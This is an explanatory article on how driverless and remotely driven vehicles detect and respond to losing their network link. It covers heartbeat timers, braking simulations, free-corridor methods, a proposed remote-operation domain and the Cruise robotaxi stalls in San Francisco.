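# Automated Vehicles Without a Network Connection: Handling Errors On Board and Involving the Occupants

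## Who can control an automated vehicle, and what the radio link is for

An automated vehicle does all the driving with its own sensors and computers, at least on some roads and in some conditions. When nobody sits at the wheel, the operating company's staff normally stay in radio contact so they can advise the vehicle in an unusual situation, talk to its passengers and send a crew. Much of this communication runs over mobile phone networks, which have gaps and outages. The vehicle therefore needs a way to handle errors by itself, and its designers must decide what to ask of the occupants and what to tell them.

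Suppose a driverless car with two passengers enters a valley where its modem has no signal. Around a bend, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The car can only get past by crossing the lane divider, which its software does not do on its own. *Smart Choices*, by the US robotaxi developer Motional, describes the normal procedure. The car stops, its software generates several ways forward, and a remote employee confirms one of them or draws another, ideally within seconds. The car checks again that the path is clear before it moves. Without a signal, the car cannot reach that employee. It can wait, turn back, look for a better place to stop or, if its designers allow it, take a path that nobody has confirmed. The right choice depends first on who is responsible for the driving when something fails.

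### Who must act on a failure

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct any failure at once. At Level 3 the occupant, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, may stop watching but must be able to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), a Level 3 car gives an inattentive driver some time to get ready, while a Level 4 system never falls back on a driver and must deal with the problem itself. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no limits on where and when the car can drive.

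In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 user must do more than answer a signal. The user must also respond to vehicle failures that affect driving, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop. None of these duties depends on the radio. Losing the radio signal doesn't change a Level 4 car's responsibility either.

At Levels 3 to 5, the automated driving system (ADS) drives the vehicle. It consists of the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Its operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. An ADS built for dry city streets is outside its operating domain in snow.

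When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that gets it there, such as changing lanes and rolling slowly onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car that brakes without examining its surroundings may happen to reach a minimal risk condition, but has done nothing to minimize risk on the way. The paper also cites work that distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because the risk in the stopped position can still be unacceptably high. The car at the fallen tree is stopped and stable, but it stands in a traffic lane just past a bend. It is debatable whether this counts as a minimal risk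 condition, and Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) described the SAE term as ambiguous. A proposed amendment to a draft UN technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### Advice from a distance, driving from a distance

Remote assistance and remote driving are different jobs. In remote assistance, a human gives information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. BSI, the British standards body, also lists remote monitoring as a separate class in its guide to remote operation.

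When the link fails, a remotely assisted vehicle loses an adviser, while a remotely driven one loses its driver. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) explains that if the car has no automation able to take over, nothing on board can continue driving, and immediate braking is a simple but unsafe substitute. Brettin and colleagues add a mixed case, in which a remote operator guides an ADS through a construction site outside its operating domain. If the link drops halfway, the operator can no longer help, and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for, so its makers cannot count on it even for a minimal risk maneuver.

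In early 2026 seven US companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only give information or advice and that the truck follows a suggestion only when it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar accounts. Only Tesla wrote that its staff may take direct control of a car, as a last resort. They may take over when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, and wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

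All seven companies claim that the ADS would reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* contrasts this claim with a finding by US crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case does not show how often this happens, but it does show that a remote assistant's answer can make the car's behavior worse as well as better.

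Much of this advice takes the form of a confirmation request, in which the ADS sends its plan to a human before carrying it out. May Mobility's letter describes staff approving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior. According to Waymo's letter, its ADS may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before a human replies. A missing reply matters little in these cases. The fallen tree is a harder case because the software will not cross the divider without an answer.

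### The people who remain

Besides remote staff, three other kinds of people may be able to influence the vehicle. Their options change unequally when the link fails.

| Person | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Answer requests, talk to passengers, send a field crew | Cannot reach the vehicle; may notice its silence and send a crew to its last known position |
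| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | Resumes driving on a takeover request or an evident failure | Same |
| Passenger without driving controls | Calls staff through the car; uses any stop button or door release | Keeps the button and the door; can phone only if their own phone has signal |
| First responder (police, fire, ambulance) | Directs traffic; may get staff to help move the vehicle | Has only the controls and instructions that work at the vehicle itself |

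A passenger in the back of a Level 4 car has no duty to drive and often no means to, so losing contact with remote staff does not make the passenger a reserve driver. Even when the link works, it may not connect the passenger to the right employee. According to Motional's letter, the staff who help the car through difficult spots see only its outward-facing sensors and cameras, and have no access to cabin cameras or audio. Tesla's remote staff can talk with riders and lock or unlock the doors. Anything that staff can do only by radio, including unlocking a door, needs an onboard equivalent if it is to remain possible when the link is lost.

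### What travels over the link

The vehicle sends the company status data (position, speed, faults), camera video, confirmation requests and the passengers' side of voice calls. The company sends the vehicle answers, changes of route or destination, voice, and updates to maps and road closures.

Of all the traffic on the radio link, remote driving requires the most data and the most punctual delivery. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), which reports delays measured on a city testbed in Modena, describes it as a continuous video stream going up and control commands coming down. The transmission delay, or latency, adds to the driver's reaction time. Senator Markey's office cites research that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The effect of a delay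 depends heavily on speed. The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility reports that delays of up to 850 milliseconds did not affect maneuverability in tests at no more than 6 km/h. In 850 milliseconds, a vehicle travels 1.4 m at 6 km/h and almost 12 m at 50 km/h.

Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the ADS keeps monitoring the road. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Most of the wait for an answer is the time a person takes to look and respond.

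Inside its operating domain, an ADS needs none of this radio traffic to keep the vehicle in its lane and away from other road users. Zoox told the senator that its ADS can operate fully without a connection to remote staff, including when it pulls over to reach a minimal risk condition. A stored map also works without a connection, but it goes out of date. If a crew closed a street ten minutes ago, the vehicle has to recognize the cones itself.

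Yet several companies stop the vehicle when it loses its connection. Nuro's vehicles automatically come to a safe state after a total loss of connectivity. Motional's do the same, which the company says is "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. Senator Markey's office reads such stops as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human information. That is hard to dispute for the service as a whole, because a disconnected vehicle cannot proceed when it needs a human to answer a question, and its passengers cannot call for help through it. The claim goes too far if it includes steering and braking, which the ADS performs throughout. A company that stops its cars when the link is lost has judged that the need for human help could arise at any moment. Stopping also creates risks, which depend on where the car stops. Legal requirements for a lost connection vary by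 jurisdiction.

### How a vehicle detects link loss

A radio link usually fails without warning, and the vehicle can observe only that messages have stopped arriving. Engineers therefore have one end send a short "alive" message, or heartbeat, at a fixed rate. The other end runs a timer that restarts with each heartbeat, and it treats the link as lost if the timer passes a threshold. Spacecraft use a similar timer for commands from Earth.

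The method also works between programs inside one vehicle. *HALO* (2025), on the safety architecture of driverless race cars, describes a monitor that stops the car when too much time has passed since the last heartbeat. In one variant, the heartbeat is a number that rises by one each time, so the monitor can identify which messages went missing.

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, give specific timeouts for a remotely controlled wheelchair. Its main computer sends ten heartbeats a second to a separate safety controller, over the same cable that carries the remote operator's commands. The design permits a threshold of three to five missed beats. The team chose five, so after 500 milliseconds without a valid message the controller sets the speed to zero, then applies the brake after another 1,000 milliseconds. The chair stays still until the operator opens a new session and deliberately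 re-engages the control. The team has not yet tested this behavior. The timeouts also may not suit a car, because a wheelchair at walking pace can stop in places where a car should not.

For a car, the cost of waiting is easy to calculate. If the sender transmits a heartbeat every *T* seconds and the receiver tolerates *N* misses, a car moving at speed *v* can travel up to

*d* = *v* × *N* × *T*

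before it registers the loss. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, three misses at ten beats a second take 0.3 seconds and about 4.2 m. Five misses take 0.5 seconds and 6.9 m. At 120 km/h the same five misses take 16.7 m. If a remote human was doing the driving, the car covers that distance with nobody in control, and its braking distance comes on top.

A shorter timer reduces the distance but trips on brief gaps. Suppose each heartbeat independently has a 1% chance of going missing. At ten beats a second, three misses in a row would occur about once every 28 hours of driving, and five in a row about once every 32 years. Across a fleet of 1,000 cars, the three-miss rule would produce a false alarm every couple of minutes, and the five-miss rule one about every twelve days. In practice, losses cluster under bridges and when the modem switches between masts, which makes long gaps more common than this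 example suggests, so a designer would have to measure how long gaps last on the actual routes.

The timer also cannot detect a constant delay. If every message arrives two seconds late, the messages still arrive at regular intervals and the timer never expires. Partly for this reason, Chandra and colleagues put a time stamp on each command, and they state that a deployed version must also check each command's age.

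An ADS that is driving can use a much longer timer than a remotely driven car, since its sensors keep monitoring the road during the gap. However, a longer timer delays the ADS in detecting that nobody will answer a question or a passenger's call. The companies' letters to Senator Markey give no figure for how long their vehicles wait.

### Link loss, server failure and unanswered requests

Even a well-chosen timer shows only that no reply has arrived, and three different problems can look this way from inside the vehicle. In link loss, the vehicle's radio or the network has failed. In a server failure, the network is up but the company's central computers have stopped working. With an unanswered request, the radio and servers both work, but no human replies in time, perhaps because too many vehicles have sent questions at once.

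Aurora's rule treats a lost link, a server failure and an unanswered request alike. If a specialist does not respond, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway, so a wrong diagnosis of the cause cannot make the truck less safe. The rule does not settle how long to wait or whether driving on would help, which depend on the cause. If the link is lost in a valley, the signal may return a few hundred meters further along. If a server fails, driving on does not help, and the whole fleet loses its human help at the same time. If the link works but nobody answers, waiting may be enough, and the car can still send its position and play a message to the passengers.

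Companies can prepare for each cause separately. Waymo reassigns work to another center when one has an outage. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them, move sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis on offer. Reducing the number of robotaxis helps when there are too few staff. Waymo reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That is plenty when requests are scattered, but it leaves little spare capacity when many cars need help at once.

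The vehicle can also narrow down the cause if its designers give it more than one indicator to check. Motional monitors the signal strength of its cars' 4G connections, and a modem with no signal points to link loss. If the signal is good, a missing heartbeat from the company's server points to a server failure, although a fault elsewhere in the network can produce the same result. An automatic receipt for each confirmation request would show that the request has reached a working queue and is waiting for a person. The car at the fallen tree can identify the problem easily because its modem has no signal, and turning back toward the last place with coverage would probably restore the link. A car in a city center with full signal but no receipt or answer has much less information about the cause.

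## A remotely driven car loses its link

In a remotely driven car with no ADS, the only driver is at the other end of the radio link. The Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law of England and Wales, says remote driving is likely to be used to deliver rental cars to customers' doors. Suppose one of these cars is traveling at 50 km/h along a city street, with an ordinary car close behind. The remote driver watches live video and may also receive other data. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a 5G experiment in which the driver also had a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's speed and steering angle, and the positions of obstacles. When the link fails, the driver's video freezes and steering commands stop reaching the car. The engine, brakes and steering still work, but nothing on board can drive the car.

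A server failure has the same effect if the video or the commands pass through the company's computers. If the remote driver faints at the controls, however, the link keeps delivering messages and the car's heartbeat timer never expires, so the company would need a separate check on the driver.

### Why the car brakes

A remotely driven car that loses its link has to stop. If it drove on with the steering wheel straight, it would leave its lane at the next bend, and if it held the wheel at its last angle, it would leave the lane where the bend ends. The simplest way to stop is to brake hard at once. A human driver who suddenly couldn't see the road would probably do the same, because hard braking minimizes the distance traveled blind.

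Developers commonly program the vehicle to stop when it loses its link. In the remote-driving concept in *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a complete network loss triggers an emergency-stop state, in which the vehicle stops, reports the event to the operator and waits for new instructions. *Test Cases*, from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, includes a trial in which someone switches off the Wi-Fi access point while a remote operator is driving. The vehicle passes if it starts a safety stop. Such a trial doesn't test whether stopping is safe with traffic behind the vehicle.

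*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, by Leon Brettin and three colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, argues that the driver assistance already in many cars cannot take over when the link fails. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and triggering it at other times can be hazardous. It reduces the harm but does not guarantee that the car avoids the crash, and it does not perform the rest of the driving task. Level 2 assistance steers and controls speed, but it needs human supervision, which the remote driver cannot provide without the link.

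The objection to a manufacturer relying on Level 2 lane-keeping assistance is that it was not designed to work unsupervised, and nobody would be there to correct it if it misread the lane markings. It might well hold the lane for the few seconds that a stop takes, though, and do better than a locked steering wheel. The Braunschweig team did not test fallbacks that steer, and accepts that some could perform better than braking in a straight line.

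### The car behind

The team is mainly concerned about the driver behind, who cannot tell that the car has lost its radio link. Drivers can anticipate braking at a red light or in fog, but when a car brakes hard on an open street, their only warning is its brake lights and perhaps its hazard lights.

To find out whether this matters at ordinary following distances, the team ran a simulation based on drone recordings of traffic on one straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They filtered the recordings for pairs of vehicles in which a car or van was clearly following another vehicle, with no pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist nearby. Each video frame of each pair became a start scene, about 186,000 in all. The simulation then treated the vehicle in front as remotely driven, cut its link and made it brake to a stop. Both vehicles could only move straight ahead.

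The result depends on how the driver behind reacts, so the team used two models. The sudden braking model does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The intelligent driver model, which traffic researchers normally use to study congestion, adjusts the car's acceleration continuously. With the team's settings, the acceleration in m/s² is

0.73 × [1 − (*v*/50)⁴ − (*G*/*g*)²]

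where *v* is the speed in km/h, *g* is the actual gap and *G* is the gap the driver would like, at least 24 m at 50 km/h. If the actual gap is half the desired one at that speed, the formula gives braking of about 2.9 m/s². This simulated driver therefore brakes progressively as the gap closes, again after a reaction delay and never harder than 3.41 m/s².

The limit of 3.41 m/s² is a compromise. The studies the team cites put everyday braking at roughly 2 to 3 m/s² and emergency braking at 6 m/s² or more, but many drivers do not brake as hard as their car allows. In one set of runs the front vehicle also braked at 3.41 m/s², and in another it braked at half that rate. The table gives the percentage of start scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

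| Reaction time of driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s²: sudden braking model | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s²: intelligent driver model | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s²: sudden braking model | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s²: intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
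| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

The reaction times in the lower rows are plausible. The team cites US research that uses 2 seconds as a reaction time covering the vast majority of drivers, and American highway engineers assume 2.5 seconds. At 2 seconds, gentler braking by the front car cuts the collision share by more than half in both models. At 2.5 seconds, it still helps in the sudden braking model but makes almost no difference in the other, where the driver starts late and then brakes progressively.

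A worked example shows why gentler braking usually helps so much. Both cars are traveling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 3.41 m/s², they need the same distance to stop once they start braking. The car behind simply starts 1.5 seconds later, so it needs a gap of

13.9 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 21 m.

The braking rate cancels out of this calculation, which is consistent with a further run in which both cars braked at 6.5 m/s². With a 1-second reaction and the intelligent driver model, 10% of scenes in that run ended in a collision, against 9% at the lower rate. The calculation also suggests that the sudden braking figures for matched braking are roughly the share of drivers whose time gap to the car ahead is shorter than their reaction time.

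Now let the front car brake at only 1.71 m/s². After 1.5 seconds it is about 2.6 m/s slower than the car behind, whose driver then brakes twice as hard. Their speeds match again after 3 seconds. The average speed difference over those 3 seconds is 1.3 m/s, so the gap shrinks by

1.3 m/s × 3 s ≈ 4 m

and then widens again. A following distance of 10 m, which guarantees a collision in the first case, is enough in the second.

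The percentages in the table are shares of start scenes, and the team warns against reading them as crash frequencies. Consecutive frames of the same two cars are nearly identical, so the 186,000 scenes contain far fewer independent situations. All the scenes come from one road. The filter depends on the team's judgment of what counts as following. The simulated cars behind have no automatic braking, which could prevent or soften many of the collisions. Most importantly, the simulation does not model how often links fail or how often somebody is following closely when a link fails.

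An operator could estimate those two numbers for its own routes. Suppose a remotely driven car loses its link once in 1,000 hours of driving, and another vehicle follows it as in the recordings 20% of the time. It would then have one such rear-end collision in about 62,000 hours with the 8% collision share for a 1-second reaction, or one in about 10,000 hours with the 49% share for a 2-second reaction. The simulation cannot determine which figure is closer to the truth, but it shows that an operator cannot assume the risk is negligible without measuring it.

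The severity of a rear collision also matters. In the example with matched braking, a car following at 15 m would hit the front car with a speed difference of about 18 km/h. The team cites an industry guide that assigns an injury rating to rear impacts at speeds as low as 4 to 10 km/h. If the vehicle behind is a heavy truck, the occupants of the smaller car are in much greater danger. If the front car is an empty delivery car, the collision can still injure the other driver or push the car onto a sidewalk. Even if a truck driver stops in time, the next vehicle may hit the truck.

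The team assesses the braking under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as specified but its specification or performance is inadequate. The car in the example brakes as its designers intended after losing its link, so it has not malfunctioned. The team concludes that the specification to brake hard to a standstill may therefore be inadequate, and that such braking adds collisions that would not otherwise happen, because human drivers rarely brake like this for no visible reason. The team also assumes that nobody can avoid the collision. This is reasonable for a driver who is already too close, but in the simulation more than 90% of drivers with a 1-second reaction time stopped in time.

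### The road ahead

The simulation counts only collisions from behind, so it leaves out the greater risk of hitting something ahead when the car brakes more gently. From 50 km/h, the car needs about 28 m to stop at 3.41 m/s² and about 56 m at 1.71 m/s². If a van is standing 40 m ahead, the car stops 12 m short of it under the harder braking but hits it at about 27 km/h under the gentler braking.

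The longer distance also makes steering more important. On a gentle bend with a radius of 200 m, a car whose wheels point straight ahead drifts about 2 m sideways over the first 28 m, which puts it partly outside its lane. Over 56 m it drifts almost 8 m, which could put it among oncoming traffic or on the sidewalk. A car that can only brake is therefore in danger either way, because braking hard risks a rear-end collision and braking gently takes it further along a road that nobody is watching.

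One way to handle a lost link is for the remote driver to prepare the stop before the link fails. Tang, Vetter and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed this method, called the "free corridor", in *Teleoperated road vehicles* (2014). The system calculates the strip of road that the car would cover if it braked at that moment and draws it over the remote driver's video. The driver must keep this strip clear at all times. If the link fails, the car brakes along the strip, so it must be able to follow a path on its own.

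The method uses the remote driver's judgment while it is still available, but the Braunschweig team points out that nobody has settled how far ahead the corridor should reach. If the car takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 1.71 m/s², the corridor must be about 63 m long at 50 km/h. A remote driver who kept that much road clear in city traffic would drive with a gap of four and a half seconds, and other cars would keep moving into it. Emergency braking at 6.5 m/s² shortens the corridor to about 22 m, close to an ordinary following distance, but it endangers the driver behind, which gentler braking was supposed to avoid.

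Even a short corridor can be impractical on streets where parked vehicles stick out into the lane or roadworks shift the lanes sideways, because the remote driver cannot keep the whole strip clear. The remote driver can also check the corridor only for obstacles that are already there. A pedestrian hidden behind a van can step into it after the link has failed, when nobody can react. The team acknowledges that human drivers and automated systems also miss hidden pedestrians, but they can at least brake harder once the person appears.

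Later work has tried to refine the method. *Safe Corridor*, also from Munich, bases the safety concept on trajectories, meaning planned paths with a speed for each point. In *Trajectory Guidance*, the remote operator likewise gives the vehicle a trajectory to follow instead of steering it continuously. At each time step the vehicle generates a new maneuver with an adapted path and speed, so it already has a path to steer along when the link fails. Brettin and colleagues describe an approach that estimates the risk that moving objects will enter the planned path from the side, and slows the vehicle or chooses a different braking rate accordingly. This requires onboard software that can detect those objects and predict their movements, so the car must be able to do more than brake.

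### Slower speeds and better-covered routes

Operators can also make link loss less likely and less dangerous. Driving more slowly is the most dependable measure, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. From 30 km/h, a gentle stop at 1.71 m/s² takes about 20 m, less than the harder stop needs from 50 km/h. The slower car can therefore brake gently, giving the driver behind more time to react, and still travel a shorter distance while the operator cannot see the road. Low speed also makes a delayed link easier to tolerate, as the Swiss tests at walking pace suggested.

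Brettin and colleagues describe a system by Neumeier and Facchi that manages both the route and the speed of remotely driven cars. Its route planner sends them only along roads with sufficient network performance. The permitted speed depends on the current state of the network, the distance to the vehicle in front, the braking distance and the sharpness of the next curve. If messages begin to arrive late, the car slows down while the remote driver still has control.

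Choosing routes this way requires good data on where and how often the link fails, and collecting these data takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car loses its link less than once in 10,000 hours, an operator would need about 30,000 hours of driving without a loss, assuming losses are independent. A procedure by Ole Hans, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, and others therefore uses a model to predict the failure rate in a new area. The operator first checks features such as speed limits, then predicts the quality of the connection, and finally tests the connection, the vehicle and the remote drivers. The operator continues monitoring once the service is running. If conditions change, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until someone has evaluated the area again.

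These measures cannot guarantee a connection. The company does not control the phone masts or how many other people use them, and a second modem does not help if both modems depend on the same failed equipment. Even a route with excellent coverage can have an outage. A good network reduces how often a remotely driven car has to stop by itself, but the car still needs a way to do it safely.

Brettin and colleagues cite an earlier list of three abilities a remotely operated vehicle needs to handle a lost connection. It should recognize that it may soon lose the connection, take precautions before it does, and, if the connection fails anyway, stop, pull over or drive to safety on its own, depending on how long the loss lasts. A car that monitors its network could do the first two. The third requires automation that can perceive the road and steer, at least for a short time.

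### Roadworks outside the operating domain

Brettin and colleagues show why even a car with an ADS may lack that automation where the company most wants a remote driver. The ADS drives under normal conditions, and a remote driver takes over where it cannot continue. If the link fails there, the ADS may be unable to bring the car to a safe stop.

In the paper's roadworks example, the link fails while a remote driver is steering the car between the barriers, outside its operating domain. The ADS then has to find a safe way to stop there. It might confuse temporary lane markings with the permanent ones or stop in the path of construction vehicles, but it might also stop safely. Its makers do not know which it will do, and the paper calls the result an undefined state.

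The problem can also arise during the drive. If heavy rain begins after the remote driver takes over on a dry road, the ADS may no longer be able to serve as a backup. The remote driver still has control and may not notice this loss until the link fails.

SAE's standard offers little guidance here. Under it, an ADS should perform a fallback after a relevant system failure or when the vehicle leaves its operating domain. In the roadworks the car has already left that domain, so no new exit triggers the fallback. The standard also exempts a remote driver's lost connection from its usual treatment of failures and refers to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane. It distinguishes this from reaching a minimal risk condition, so a car can do what the standard describes and still stop somewhere dangerous.

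Brettin and colleagues then pose a dilemma. Inside the operating domain, the ADS can drive by itself, so a remote driver seems unnecessary. Outside it, the remote driver is useful but has no reliable backup. This overlooks a common middle case. The car at the fallen tree could stop safely behind the trunk and remain there without help, but its software needed a human's permission to cross the lane divider and continue. The important question at any location is therefore whether the vehicle can stop safely there without help, even if it cannot complete the trip.

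### Remote driving only where the car can stop itself

The 2026 paper proposes a separate operating domain for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can complete a minimal risk maneuver without a connection. This limit applies to both remote driving and remote assistance. Remote staff would be allowed to take the vehicle outside the domain of its ADS, but only where systems on board can still stop it safely.

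The authors propose a dedicated system for the minimal risk maneuver. It would have to perceive its surroundings, choose a path and stop the vehicle, but not complete trips. (ISO 23793-1, an international standard on minimal risk maneuvers, instead makes the maneuver a function of the ADS.) When the vehicle approaches the edge of the new domain, the remote driver can return control to the ADS if the ADS can handle the conditions ahead. Otherwise, the vehicle must begin the maneuver while it is still inside the domain and can reliably complete it.

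British guidance in BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (2023), also known as BSI Flex 1886, likewise calls for some self-driving capability on board, even in vehicles that never drive themselves for long. At a minimum, the vehicle must be able to carry out a minimal risk maneuver safely when the link degrades or fails. According to the passages that Brettin and colleagues quote, braking straight ahead is often "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre". The guide describes the problem as an area of continuing research, so it sets a goal without specifying a technical solution. BSI withdrew this edition in September 2024. Its successor, BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (2024), covers operating domains, vehicle speed and connectivity. It is guidance, so any binding requirement must come from the law. German rules on remote driving require a function for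 minimal risk maneuvers but do not specify what it must be able to do.

Brettin and colleagues illustrate their rule with a highway that has a speed limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive there only in dry weather. A remote driver can take over in rain, and the vehicle has a system that can complete a minimal risk maneuver on a wet road. Neither the ADS nor the remote driving system can handle snow. The manufacturer submits these limits to the authorities, who can compare them with the local climate. They might permit the vehicle to use the highway in summer but not in winter.

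If the link fails in the rain, the dedicated system takes over. A gentle stop from 80 km/h, at 1.71 m/s², takes 13 seconds and covers about 144 m. During that time the system must do all the driving on a wet road without supervision. It must stay in its lane or find a better place to stop, and watch for vehicles and debris ahead.

According to the paper, if it snows unexpectedly in summer, the ADS can still perform a minimal risk maneuver as the snow begins. That works if the weather changes directly from dry to snowy, because the ADS is then still driving inside its domain. If rain turns to snow, a remote driver is already in control and the ADS is outside its domain. The dedicated system would have to stop the vehicle before the snow exceeded that system's limits, so it would need sensors and rules that recognize the change early. The paper acknowledges that a vehicle may cross the edge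 of its domain without detecting it.

The rule makes safety engineering easier because a company whose vehicle can always stop by itself no longer has to prove that its radio link is almost perfectly reliable. Proving that would be very hard on a network that somebody else owns. Brettin and colleagues suggest that the company could then manage the link under ordinary quality control, instead of giving it one of the car industry's formal safety grades for critical components. The safety work shifts to on-board equipment, which the manufacturer can design and test. If the connection is weak, the remote driver may still be able to continue at a lower speed.

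The drawback is that remote driving can no longer handle every situation that defeats the ADS. Using it in heavy rain or at a complicated construction site, for example, requires a stopping system that works there. The authors concede that this system would count as Level 4 automation, since it has no human to fall back on. A company that chose remote driving to avoid building a Level 4 vehicle would therefore still have to build part of one. It is uncertain whether that part would be much easier to build than the whole. The system would need to operate for seconds instead of hours, but it would have to work in the places that were too difficult for the ADS.

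The paper presents the proposal as a concept and reports no vehicle that implements it. Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that operates remotely driven cars and would have to bear the cost of such a rule. The paper allows exceptions when staying put is more dangerous than driving without a backup, for example when a passenger is in imminent danger or a natural disaster is approaching. A remote driver might then knowingly take the vehicle beyond the area where it can stop itself, and accept that a lost link could cause a crash.

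## Cruise, 2022 and 2023: robotaxis that stopped when they lost contact

A robotaxi's ADS does not need a network connection to steer or brake, but cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), repeatedly stopped in the streets of San Francisco when they lost contact with the company. The best-documented cases are from May and June 2022, around the time Cruise began charging for driverless rides, and from August 2023.

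### Two outages in 2022

On the night of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars stood in the street. This account comes from internal documents that Wired obtained and the local news site SFist (2022) summarized. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders inside, or use the system that normally let them steer a stopped car to the side of the road.

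On June 28, nearly 60 cars stopped across the city over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server, according to internal messages in the same reporting. In a filing that September, the City and County of San Francisco (2022) said Cruise had fewer than 100 driverless cars in the city, so the outage probably stopped more than half of them. Thirteen stopped on Gough Street, a major one-way road, and blocked several lanes. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) later told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, that Cruise employees had to remove them by hand, which took hours. Near Golden Gate Park, robotaxis stopped in front of and behind two ordinary cars and a paratransit bus, trapping them.

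The evidence suggests that a server failure caused the June outage. Data Center Dynamics also reported a server outage, while Fortune (2024) attributed the Gough Street blockage to a bug. Both can be true if a software bug brought down the server. Cruise reported connectivity problems between the cars and their remote advisers, which a server failure would explain. The cause of the May outage is less certain. Cruise lost contact with every car at the same moment, which suggests a central failure, since a gap in radio coverage would normally affect only the cars in one area.

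These may not have been isolated events. An anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity".

### August 2023: a slow link and a changed explanation

On the evening of August 11, 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a neighborhood of narrow streets. The commission had voted the day before to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo expand their paid services. Cruise at first said the cars had stopped because a large music festival in Golden Gate Park had overloaded the phone network. The park is more than four miles from North Beach. According to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, a Cruise manager told Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, that the festival had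 affected LTE connections and the remote advisers' ability to route cars.

Five days later Cruise gave a different account, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions. More pedestrians then came into contact with it, which prolonged the delay, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The cars resumed their routes after about 15 minutes. The city was not convinced, because the cars had stopped on two streets and videos did not clearly show that one pedestrian had caused both backups.

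Even in the new account, the connection was part of the problem. Cruise said limited bandwidth had delayed its advisers' guidance to several cars, and near the park the delay and the crowds forced crews to go out and move some of them. There may also have been too few advisers. SFist (2023) reproduced an unverified social media post by someone who claimed to have heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy. If the claim is true, the cars in August 2023 had a slow connection and requests went unanswered, but the connection may never have failed completely.

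A slow link can be harder to handle than a dead one because the car's heartbeat timer may never expire and an adviser's answer can be out of date when it arrives. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) describes an example from Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot. A Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow in the video, but it had already turned red.

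### Why a car that can drive would stop

The most detailed public description of Cruise's design is a petition to NHTSA by General Motors (2022). The petition covers the Origin, a planned robotaxi without a steering wheel that was to use the same ADS as the Cruise cars already on the street. Every Origin would stay in contact with a fleet operations center, which could route the whole fleet around a closed street or an emergency. After a fault, the car would pull over at the nearest safe place or make a controlled stop in its lane, depending on how serious the fault was and what the car could still do. It would notify passengers that it could not complete the ride, and support staff would call them to explain.

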